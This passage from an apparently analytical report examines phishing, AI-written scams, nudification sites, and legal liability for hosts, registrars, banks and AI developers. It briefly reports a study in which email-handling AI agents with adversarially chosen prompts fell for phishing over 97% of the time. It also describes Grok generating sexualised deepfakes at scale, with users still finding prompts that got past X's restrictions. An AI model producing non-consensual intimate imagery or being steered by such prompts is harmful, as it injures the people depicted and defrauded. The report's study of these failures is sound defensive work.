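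The rules' effect on fraud is much less clear. Many of the 265 billion messages were presumably ordinary newsletters whose senders have now set up authentication properly. A fraudster who owns the domain "northway-redelivery" can authenticate its mail too, or send 4,000 messages a day and stay below the threshold. The rules make it harder for fraudsters to hide among legitimate senders who neglect authentication, but Google hasn't published an estimate of how much phishing this prevented.

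### Messages written by AI

Laboratory studies suggest that filters do worse on AI-written phishing, but none measures the effect on real inboxes. The strongest evidence is still the finding, cited in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, that Gmail's filter, Proofpoint's filter and the open-source SpamAssassin were all less accurate on reworded emails.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* argues that AI-written phishing is more likely to escape detection because it looks more like legitimate email. That is reasonable for a filter that judges only the text, but a filter that also checks the sender and the link might catch AI-written phishing just as often as human-written phishing.

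*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* reports that its text classifier remained effective against AI-written phishing, but the test included only 88 such emails. The researchers had generated about 300 with ChatGPT and Llama and discarded most of them as unconvincing, partly because it was hard to get the models to write realistic phishing. An attacker who asks for an ordinary business email wouldn't have that difficulty.

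AI also helps the filters. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, reports that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam than before. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but more convincing scams would also reduce reports, because people report only the scams they recognise.

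In tests, general-purpose models match or beat detectors trained for the job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, reached the 97.25% accuracy described earlier. But a mail filter needs to be far more accurate than that. The classifier tested on the 88 emails was right about 94% of the time on its main data. If its errors fell evenly on honest and fraudulent mail, someone who received 100 honest emails a day would lose about six of them, compared with Microsoft's stated rate of one in 100,000.

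Results also depend heavily on the instructions a model gets. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email on their own and found that some failed more than 97% of the time. This is a worst case, because the researchers deliberately searched for bad instructions. People in controlled phishing tests fail about 9% to 20% of the time, so a badly configured agent can be a much easier target than an employee.

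### Counting victims instead of sites

Nearly all of these figures count every site or email equally, however many people it harmed, which can be badly misleading for blocklists. In the financial company's data described earlier, the largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of visits from known customers. A blocklist that covered 18% of such attacks could protect people on about 90% of visits if it included all the largest ones, or about 2% if it included only small ones.

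The number of thefts a blocklist prevents also depends on how soon it lists the page. Suppose 1,000 people open the Northway page before the browser starts to warn them, and 80 enter their card numbers. Another 500 then see the warning and leave. At the same rate, 40 of them would have entered their card numbers, so the blocklist has prevented 40 of 120 thefts, or 33%. The page would still be counted as caught in a tally of sites.

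An older study by Akamai, a content delivery company, found that blocklists still missed more than 20% of phishing sites days after an attack began. At least 2.4 million people visited the missed sites in four months (Dark Reading's *Blacklists Miss 21% of Phishing Attacks, Internet Traffic Reveals*). To calculate the share of would-be visitors that blocklists covered, one would also need to know how many people tried to visit listed sites and saw a warning.

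Browser makers can best supply that number, at least for users who have agreed to share the addresses they visit. The companies that phishers impersonate could add the number of customers who lost money. Oest and colleagues had such data from one company, and Doupé estimates that fake pages imitating that company loaded nearly 40 million times in a year.

APWG's shared feed of phishing addresses may already be a place to combine the data. The group's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes recording, for every address in the feed, how long each blocklist took to add it and when the page went offline. APWG says its members see many expertly reported addresses that never reach a browser blocklist. The proposal would still count every address equally. But if browser makers added the number of people who opened each page before and after the warning, researchers could estimate how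 many thefts the blocklists prevent.

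## Does the answer change when the content itself is the harm?

A browser warning works against the Northway page because nobody wants to open a fake courier site. Users of a "nudification" site, however, go there deliberately to turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or a sex video. The person in the photo may never visit the site, so a warning would protect them only if it deterred the user.

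The harm also happens earlier. A sexual image made without consent is already a violation when the software produces it, and sharing it makes the injury worse. With the Northway notice, nobody loses money until someone types in a card number, and a filter, browser or bank can stop the fraud before the money goes.

### What the model can't know

Narayanan and Kapoor stopped treating non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their argument because a model can't determine whether the person in a photo consented. An adult performer could ask a model to edit their own publicity photo, and a stalker could send the same photo with the same instruction. The corrected version of *AI safety is not a model property* therefore says that a model can refuse non-consensual intimate images only by refusing all intimate images.

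But under the earlier formula for weighing use against misuse, wrongly blocking a request for a nude destroys far less value than wrongly blocking a request for an email. Refusing to write emails would make a chatbot useless to most offices, while refusing to produce nudes disappoints some artists and adult performers. Narayanan and Kapoor think refusing nudes is worth that loss, and many developers already do it.

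A developer could block even fewer legitimate requests by allowing nudes of invented people and refusing only to undress someone in an uploaded photo. A broader filter blocks more of them. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused to generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

Consent is irrelevant to sexual material depicting children, so the model can refuse to produce it without knowing whether anyone consented. The model may misjudge someone's age, but the developer can have it refuse whenever the age is in doubt. Platforms can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, which is another reason to stop it at the model.

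### Grok on X

In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok became able to edit pictures on X, the social network that xAI owned. Users made and shared huge numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls directly on X, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Euronews (2026) reports that by early January, Grok was creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children.

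In a phishing case, the model's developer, the host and the email provider each see part of the fraud. Here one company had the photo, the instruction, the account and the resulting post. It could have refused the request, blocked the post or closed the account without waiting for evidence from anyone else.

X imposed restrictions after a backlash. Euronews reports that it blocked images of real people in "revealing clothing" in some countries and limited the feature to paying subscribers, although some users still found prompts that worked. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, adds that X's January changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. X controlled every point where it could have stopped the misuse, but evidently did not use that control at every one. Repeating the first count with the same method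 would show how much the restrictions achieved.

Removing the images one by one could hardly have kept up. US law now gives a platform 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have made about 320,000 more in that time. Not all of them would have qualified for removal under that law, since a sexualised image isn't necessarily a nude.

### A duty before the image exists

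European regulators could investigate X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But as Tech Policy Press pointed out, that law covers Grok only because Grok is part of a platform. The law doesn't cover a stand-alone nudification app.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) filled that gap by adding two bans to the EU's AI Act. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, with narrow exceptions such as police work and testing a system's safeguards.

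A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make this material. It also may not offer a general-purpose system that users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from without significant technical changes, unless it has reasonable safeguards. These might include cleaned training data, refusal training, filters or a way to report misuse. The safeguards don't have to be perfect, but they should match the state of the art and demonstrably make it less likely that users get the material. A service intended for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect consent and prove that it did.

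The regulation also bans using a system to make the material, but only for "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude is therefore presumably a matter for national criminal law.

The ban also doesn't cover all the images in the Grok scandal. A fake picture of a real person in a bikini shows no intimate parts, so it falls outside the ban unless it depicts sexual activity. X's own restriction covers more than the law in this respect, at least in the countries where X applies it.

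National authorities enforce the ban against most companies. The EU's AI Office enforces it for some systems, including those built into very large platforms. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

### A duty after someone posts it

The US Take It Down Act puts its main duty on platforms. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give people a way to report intimate images shared without consent. They must remove a reported image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act. The duty covers websites, apps and other services that carry users' posts (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). People who post the images can face criminal penalties.

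| | EU ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty falls on | Companies that offer AI systems | Platforms that carry users' posts |
| What they must do | Keep banned systems off the market and build safeguards into others | Accept reports and remove images within 48 hours |
| When it acts | Before the image exists | After someone posts and reports it |
| Who enforces it | National authorities and the AI Office; individuals can also sue | The FTC; prosecutors pursue people who post |
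| Maximum fine for a company | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $53,088 per violation |

The American duty is much easier to enforce. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* notes that the FTC can check whether a platform has published the required notice by looking. A single complaint can prove a failure to remove an image if it shows that the request was valid and the image is still up. A European regulator has to decide whether a company's safeguards were reasonable, which may require access to the system.

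But a removal law depends on the victim finding the image, and some victims never will. It also does little about a nudification site that shows the result only to the person who uploaded the photo, because nobody has posted anything. The short deadline also risks false positives, because a platform that can't tell whether a report is genuine has a financial reason to delete the picture anyway.

### Nine of ten sites still online

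In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

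The first day is too soon to judge the ban. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. According to Austria's Green party, the country had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). The sites, however, had been able to prepare since July.

The sites' main response seems to have been a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture to avoid using one of a real person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude for free. The sites didn't break the ban by processing this picture, since it depicted nobody real, but a user ticking a box is very weak evidence that the person in a picture consented.

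Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need to see how the sites process photos, or need a legal way to test the sites with real images that people donate for the purpose.

### The companies behind the sites

Hosts and registrars are better placed to act against nudification sites than against phishing pages. A phishing page imitates an honest business, often hides from inspectors and may be gone in hours. A nudification site advertises what it does and needs returning customers to be able to find it, so hosts and registrars have plenty of time to investigate and little reason to mistake its purpose. Losing a well-known address should also hurt the site more than losing a week-old domain hurts a phisher.

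Many of those suppliers are well-known companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined 85 sites in its 2025 study *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Mantzarlis found that the leading sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google in December 2026. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that the sites' infrastructure was highly concentrated, often with the same few connected operators behind several sites.

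Some of these services are harder to replace than others. A site that loses Google sign-in can ask for an email address instead. Losing its host or domain is more disruptive, but the operator can look for another.

Payment companies often prohibit this business, but the sites disguise it. CBS News reported that Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, and others sent payments through sham websites that claimed to sell things like flowers and photography lessons. ISD found that sites also displayed familiar payment logos but routed the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some accept Telegram Stars, credits that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Blocking the easy payment methods could still reduce sales, because images start at about $1 and some customers might not bother with a complicated payment.

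Advertising and search bring in customers. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's services in 2025. Meta could have rejected each one before anybody saw it. Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined* (2025), a Dutch investigation, found lists of nudification sites among the first Google results.

The evidence on app stores conflicts. Offlimits found no apps in Apple's or Google's store specifically for making nudes, while Indicator says nudification tools often have apps in both. Both could be right if developers list the apps as ordinary photo editors. The Commission considers app stores an important route for these apps and has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep them from spreading.

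None of this pressure has visibly shrunk the trade. San Francisco's city attorney began suing site operators in August 2024 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Ten leading sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, and the top ten had 38 million a year later. The two lists may contain different sites, so the growth could be smaller than it looks, but a fall seems unlikely.

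### Open-weight image models

Refusals by the big commercial models don't stop an operator who runs an open-weight one. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, which Alibaba makes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the marginal risk from open models substantial for these images, though they judged it low for automatically finding software flaws. A phishing email written by an open model still has to get past the recipient's filter, but nothing comparable protects a person whose photo is already on the attacker's computer.

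Developers can make an open-weight model worse at generating sexual images before releasing it. Anderljung and Hazell note that Stable Diffusion 2.0's developer removed sexual material from its training data. But people who had already downloaded an earlier version could keep using it.

Under the EU ban, the site operator is clearly responsible, because the service exists to make the banned material. Whether the model's developer is also responsible depends on how much the operator had to change. If the model as released would undress people in photos, the developer needed reasonable safeguards. If the operator had to retrain it heavily, the developer has a good defence. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that open-source developers who took proper precautions shouldn't be liable for other people's misuse, and the final text comes close to that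 position.

Closing the websites could prevent a lot of abuse even though open-weight models would remain available. Anyone with the right computer and some skill can run one privately, but the ten sites got 38 million visits in a month, and many of those visitors presumably couldn't or wouldn't set up the software themselves.

### What removal can repair

In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. *Targeted and Ignored* describes 50 members, including about one in six of the women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most were associated with it rather than depicted in it. Eight women had manipulated images online at the time. For 22 members, the search found pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's portrait or biography.

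For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on domains that had already been removed, so their names remained attached to pornography. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain once the authorities seize it. They also want hosts, registrars and payment companies to be legally required to check whom they serve.

After a phishing page comes down, it collects no more card numbers, and a bank can cancel the stolen ones and refund the money. Removing an intimate image from a site helps the victim because people can no longer see it there, but it doesn't delete the copies people have saved or make anyone forget it. Prevention therefore matters more for these images, even if it means refusing some honest requests.

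| | Phishing notice | Sexual image of an adult without consent | Sexual image of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm occurs | When the victim acts on it | When someone makes or shares it | When someone makes or shares it |
| What the model can't tell | Whether the sender is honest | Whether the person consented | Sometimes the person's age |
| Cost of refusing every such request | Very high | Low to moderate | Almost none |
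| What later action can repair | Often the money | Further viewing, in part | Further viewing, in part |

Some crimes use content that is itself harmful to extort money. A blackmailer may make a fake nude of someone and demand money to keep it private. The bank may be able to stop the payment, but the blackmailer still has the picture.

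## Whom does the law make responsible?

The fraudster behind the Northway scam owes the victims their money, but police often can't find the fraudster or the money in such cases. So the law has to decide which of the other companies must act, and which must pay if they don't. A bank may owe a refund even if it did nothing wrong. A European host generally owes nothing until it knows about the page, and the company whose model wrote the notice will probably never owe anything.

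### American hosts can ignore complaints

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection covers social networks, and courts have extended it to web hosts such as GoDaddy. A victim who sued the host of the Northway page would probably lose, even if the host had ignored ten accurate complaints.

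An appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service does not become liable for content because someone has complained about it. The court reasoned that such liability would give services an incentive to delete whatever people complained about. The disabling of itch.io over one fan page suggests that this worry was reasonable.

Section 230 therefore gives a host no reason to prevent phishing pages or remove them quickly. Hosts have other reasons, such as the risk that blocklist operators will start to distrust all their servers. Section 230 also doesn't affect federal criminal law or trademark law, so the real Northway could sue over the use of its name even where customers who lost money couldn't sue. Meta brought a trademark case against Freenom, which stopped taking registrations around the time the case became public in 2023. The companies settled a year later, and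 Freenom agreed to leave the domain business.

Under another part of Section 230, a service isn't liable for restricting material in good faith if it considers the material objectionable, or for giving others the tools to do so. Congress wanted to undo a 1995 ruling that had treated Prodigy, an early online service, as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. This protection makes it hard for a real courier to sue an email provider that sends the courier's notices to the spam folder.

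In 2019, however, an appeals court refused to apply this protection to Malwarebytes, one of the companies whose browser protection Kaur and colleagues tested, because a competitor alleged that Malwarebytes had blocked its software to take its customers. Filter operators still face fairly little legal risk for honest mistakes, so they can be strict, and the people they wrongly block bear most of the consequences.

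### European hosts must act once they know

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* protects a host from liability for a customer's illegal content as long as the host doesn't know about it. To keep that protection once it knows, the host must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. A complaint counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A screenshot of a fake bank login page on the wrong domain would usually be enough. EU law has relied on a knowledge standard since the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, as *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains.

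This rule rewards quick removal but not prevention. Suppose 100 people each lose €300 to a phishing page. In the data Oest and colleagues analysed, 63% of victims had visited before anyone detected the page. On that pattern, €18,900 of the €30,000 would be lost before anyone could tell the host. The host owes nothing for that loss, and if it removes the page promptly once told, it owes nothing for the other €11,100 either. Checking the customer before the page went online might have saved the whole €30,000, but the host would have paid for the check without gaining any legal benefit.

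Hosts don't lose their protection just because they search their own servers for fraud, but they have to act on what they find. No authority may require them to monitor everything they store.

The act also requires online marketplaces to collect traders' identities, and platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check, which the Commission said exposed users to scams.

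Courts can also find a duty to prevent harm in other laws. *Russmedia*, decided the same month, concerned a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law required the marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. The marketplace could not use hosting immunity to avoid these duties. The ruling wouldn't help with a fake courier page, which contains no sensitive data about anyone, but it shows that a notice-based immunity needn't rule out checks before publication.

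### Registrars and the rest of the account

For generic domain endings such as .com, registrars' main duties come from their contracts with ICANN. Since April 2024, those contracts have required registrars to act on good evidence of phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers, the redirection of visitors to fake sites, or spam that delivers any of these. A fake shop that takes money and sends nothing may not fit any of these categories.

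ICANN can end a registrar's accreditation, but its contract with the registrar gives victims no right to sue. Interisle calls the result a negative externality because registrars and registries can profit from sales while others bear the losses.

In the first six months of the new rules, ICANN opened 192 investigations, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. Interisle's count of blocklisted domains suggests that attackers were buying about 23,000 a day in 2025, so the suspensions equal about three hours of purchases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ICANN, because it mostly steps in when a registrar has failed to act on a complaint, and registrars suspend many domains on their own.

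The .top ending is a better test of what enforcement achieves. A breach notice can make a registry answer complaints without changing how it sells domains. ICANN notified the .top registry in July 2024 that it was in breach of its contract over its handling of phishing reports. In 2025, according to Interisle, attackers bought 1.8 million new .top domains that ended up on blocklists, 35% of all new .top domains. A Hong Kong company took over responsibility for .top in January 2026.

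A registrar that confirms one phishing domain doesn't currently have to look at the customer's others, as webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) explains. The attacker may lose one name and keep the rest until somebody reports each of them. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from GNSO, the body that develops ICANN's policy on generic domain endings, proposes requiring the registrar to investigate associated domains, using whatever account details, naming patterns and shared servers it can reasonably examine.

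In the .pink case described earlier, the proposed check would probably have led the registrar from the blocklisted domains to the 365 that blocklists had missed. The check would have been less effective against FUNNULL, which split numbered domains among several registrars, because each registrar would check only the domains it manages.

The proposal exempts hacked websites and warns registrars not to assume that domains belong together because they share a reseller or a privacy service. It requires an investigation, not a mass suspension. Investigating could still take a lot of work. Domain Incite, an industry news site, mentions 116,000 confirmed abuse cases in data shared during the discussions, each of which could require a check.

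A registrar may also avoid some investigations by waiting for complaints instead of looking for abuse. The duty to investigate begins when it has evidence, whether from a complaint or from its own analysis, but GNSO only encourages registrars to monitor their domains.

GNSO has postponed a second process, on software that buys domains automatically, even though such software was the feature most strongly associated with malicious domains in the regression by Nosyk and colleagues. GAC, the committee through which governments advise ICANN, wants enforceable duties covering such software before ICANN introduces its next round of domain endings. The first process should take about 18 months from January 2026, according to CENTR's *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed* (2026). That is fast for ICANN, but registrars will then need time to implement any new rules.

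### Identity checks under EU law

Article 28 of the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, does require prevention. Registries and registrars must collect accurate names and contact details and have procedures for verifying them. They must also answer within 72 hours when someone with a legitimate reason makes a proper request for the data. The article also applies to country endings such as .de, which ICANN's abuse contracts don't cover.

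How much the directive hinders fraudsters depends on the checks each country requires. Its explanatory text suggests verifying at least one way of contacting the customer, and a disposable email address might pass that test. Requiring an identity document would make buying domains in bulk much harder. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't fully done so.

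Neither ICANN's contracts nor Article 28 requires a hosting platform to check who is using its free subdomains. In a CircleID article, Mohamed Hamed describes a hypothetical bank that complains to the registrar about a fake page on pages.dev, a domain that Cloudflare owns and shares among its customers. Only Cloudflare can remove that page without taking down the rest of the domain, but ICANN treats Cloudflare only as the domain's owner. In the EU, the bank can send Cloudflare a notice under the Digital Services Act. Section 230 creates no equivalent duty to handle such notices in the United States.

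### Refunds for stolen card and login details

The Northway victim can get money back from the bank without proving that a host or registrar did anything wrong. The payments count as unauthorised because the gang used the stolen card without permission. US federal law caps a customer's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. EU law has a similar €50 limit for payments made with stolen details, although customers can lose more if they were grossly negligent.

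The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a 15 October ruling on what happens when a bank blames the customer. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster took about €700. Her bank refused to refund her, arguing that she had been grossly negligent.

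The court ruled that a bank must first refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The bank can then try to recover the money, but it must prove that the customer was grossly negligent. It may withhold the initial refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

This protection may not last long. The EU is about to replace its payment rules, and the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) lets a bank withhold the refund if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to explain its refusal. It still has to prove its case, but the customer does not have the money in the meantime.

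A refund duty gives banks a different incentive from the one hosts have. The bank bears the loss from the first victim onward, even if no one has reported the page. If it prevents ten thefts by requiring customers to log in to its app before adding a card to a wallet, it avoids ten refunds. The incentive is weaker where the bank can argue that the customer was careless.

### Did UK refunds reduce fraud?

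Victims have traditionally had much less legal protection when they make the payment themselves. If the Northway notice had persuaded someone to transfer £300 to the gang's account, the bank might have owed nothing because it had followed its customer's instructions. In Britain this is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Before the rule, the receiving bank had little financial reason to ask whether a new customer was collecting money for a gang.

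Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) is the best available test of whether moving liability increases prevention. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned this evaluation of its own policy. Losses from scams in the policy's first year were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

| | 2023, before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
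| APP fraud per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on international transfers, outside the rule | £21 million | £60 million in 2025 |
| Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, outside the rule | £59 million | £153 million in 2025 |

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier had no unaffected banks to compare against and compared firms with each other instead. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. Firms also told Frontier that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls or to do so sooner.

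Firms with the most to lose may have done the most to prevent fraud, but the pattern doesn't prove this, because a firm that has an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, whatever the law requires. The rule's true effect could also be larger than £73 million, since fraud might have grown without it as AI made scams more convincing.

Some of the fraud probably moved. Losses on international transfers rose by £39 million, which would offset just over half of the £73 million if the rule caused the entire rise. The two figures use different dates for scams, so the comparison is rough. Cryptocurrency losses rose more, but that rise is harder to interpret because it began before the rule and many of these payments are already included in the £73 million calculation.

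Frontier found no evidence for critics' worry that mandatory refunds will make customers careless, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reached the same view after 18 months. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and people are unlikely to rely on a guarantee they don't know about. It would be worth checking again for carelessness when more consumers know about the policy.

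The regulator also reports that victims have got back 88% of their losses, compared with Frontier's figure of 65%. The higher figure appears to count only claims that the rule covers. Frontier's also includes losses that banks don't have to refund, such as money sent to cryptocurrency exchanges.

### The platforms that carry the advertisements

The UK rule requires nothing of the website where the victim found the scam, even though the site may have made money from it. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta had also estimated that its users saw 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day. Meta called the 10% figure rough and overly inclusive.

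According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspicious advertisers more. Higher prices may discourage some fraudsters, but Meta earns more from each one who pays. The high threshold means that honest advertisers are rarely banned by mistake, but many probable scams stay up.

American scam victims can't easily get compensation from Meta. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), an appeals court held that Section 230 blocked a claim that Meta had been negligent, but not a claim that it had broken its promise to combat scam advertisements. A platform could respond to the ruling by doing more against scams or by promising less.

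The EU's payment reform would give banks a way to recover money from platforms. If fraud began with something published online, the bank would have to notify the host. A host that knew about illegal content and didn't remove it quickly would have to compensate the bank for refunds to the victims. Banks are much better placed to enforce this than individual victims, because they have lawyers and can combine thousands of small losses.

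A host that responds promptly to a notice still pays nothing for people defrauded before the notice arrived. A bank also can't reclaim from the host money that it never had to refund. When a customer is tricked into making a payment, the reform requires the bank to refund it only if the fraudster posed as that bank (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). This refund right doesn't apply if the fraudster posed as a courier.

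The reform requires the largest platforms and search engines to check whether advertisers of regulated financial services, such as investments and loans, have permission to offer them. That could stop many fake investment schemes, but it wouldn't cover a fake shop or a fake Northway. Renew Europe (2025), a liberal group in the European Parliament, described the requirement more broadly when it welcomed the reform, citing Meta's figures and saying that platforms would have to check their advertisers.

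Phone and email companies would also have to take measures against impersonation, including faked caller numbers. Another clause addresses a weakness similar to the one exploited in the Northway fraud. A bank's payment app activated remotely would not work for four hours unless the customer had changed the delay beforehand, so a gang trying to use a stolen login on its own phone would have to wait while the bank warned the customer. However, the clause concerns the bank's own app and may not apply to a card added to an Apple or Google wallet.

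The Council backed the reform by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the reform will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks probably could not bill platforms before late 2028.

### Liability for failing to take precautions

Australia will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027. A single ombudsman service will handle complaints against all three industries, so victims won't have to work out first which company was at fault.

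Under Australia's scams prevention framework, companies could face penalties of up to A$50 million per violation and lawsuits from victims, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), a law firm. Draft rules published in May would also make refunds automatic for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. It is too early to measure the framework's effect on losses. Under existing law, the banking regulator has already obtained a A$35 million penalty from one bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. Registrars, web hosts and AI developers aren't among the first industries the framework covers.

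Since December 2024, Singapore has had a simpler system for phishing that leads to unauthorised payments. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts properly, the phone company pays. If both complied, the victim gets nothing under the scheme.

Singapore's rules let a company stop once it has taken a set list of precautions. UK banks owe most refunds even after taking every recommended step, so they have to keep looking for better precautions. But Singapore's approach can cover companies that never handle the money, and it doesn't make them pay for frauds they had no reasonable way to prevent.

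### The company whose model wrote the notice

None of these payment rules requires a model developer to share the loss. The nudification ban puts duties directly on companies that offer AI systems, but someone who loses money to an AI-written phishing message would have to rely on more general law.

An American developer might first invoke Section 230, which protects services from claims over information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover anyone even partly responsible for creating that information. If the fraudster types one sentence and the model writes the whole Northway notice, the developer looks at least partly responsible for the wording. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it shouldn't protect generative AI. The developer's case would be stronger if the fraudster had written the notice and only asked the model to translate it.

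The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, because Meta's advertising tools might have helped create the content. If a company can lose its legal protection by automatically adjusting an advertisement, it should face a greater risk of losing it when it writes the complete message.

Two American court decisions from May 2025 left the matter open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT. Neither company had relied on Section 230 when the courts ruled, and neither case concerned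 a user who defrauded someone else.

Even without Section 230, a victim would struggle to prove negligence, which requires showing that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the loss. A criminal's deliberate act can break the causal link between the carelessness and the loss, but it generally doesn't if that crime was the danger the developer should have guarded against. Phishing is easy to foresee, so the developer couldn't rely on blaming the criminal alone.

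The victim faces a harder problem if the fraudster could have got the same notice from another model. A refusal would then not have prevented the loss, so the developer's failure to refuse didn't cause it in the usual legal sense. Kapoor and colleagues use marginal risk to judge whether a model needs restricting, and it would matter in court for much the same reason. The victim also has to find out which model wrote the notice. Even then, many American states limit negligence claims between strangers when the only harm is lost money.

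A victim could instead argue that the developer knowingly helped the fraudster. The US Supreme Court made that kind of argument harder in June 2025 with *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico alleged that gun makers knew that some dealers supplied traffickers, but the court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided those sales. General knowledge that some customers will break the law, and a failure to do more about it, weren't enough.

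By analogy, a developer doesn't assist the Northway fraud just because it knows that some of its users are scammers. It would be more likely to be held liable if its staff had identified this particular account and kept serving it. Account monitoring, which seemed the most promising model-level control for phishing, could therefore produce evidence against the developer. A sensible developer would close the account, but the risk might lead a careless one to avoid monitoring.

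In a case closer to phishing, the FTC in 2024 accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews. The tool could turn a brief request into a detailed review with facts the customer hadn't supplied. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature, but the FTC cancelled the order in December 2025 after concluding that its own complaint had been legally inadequate. The same theory would be harder to use against a general chatbot that wrote a parcel notice, because a review-writing tool has a much narrower purpose.

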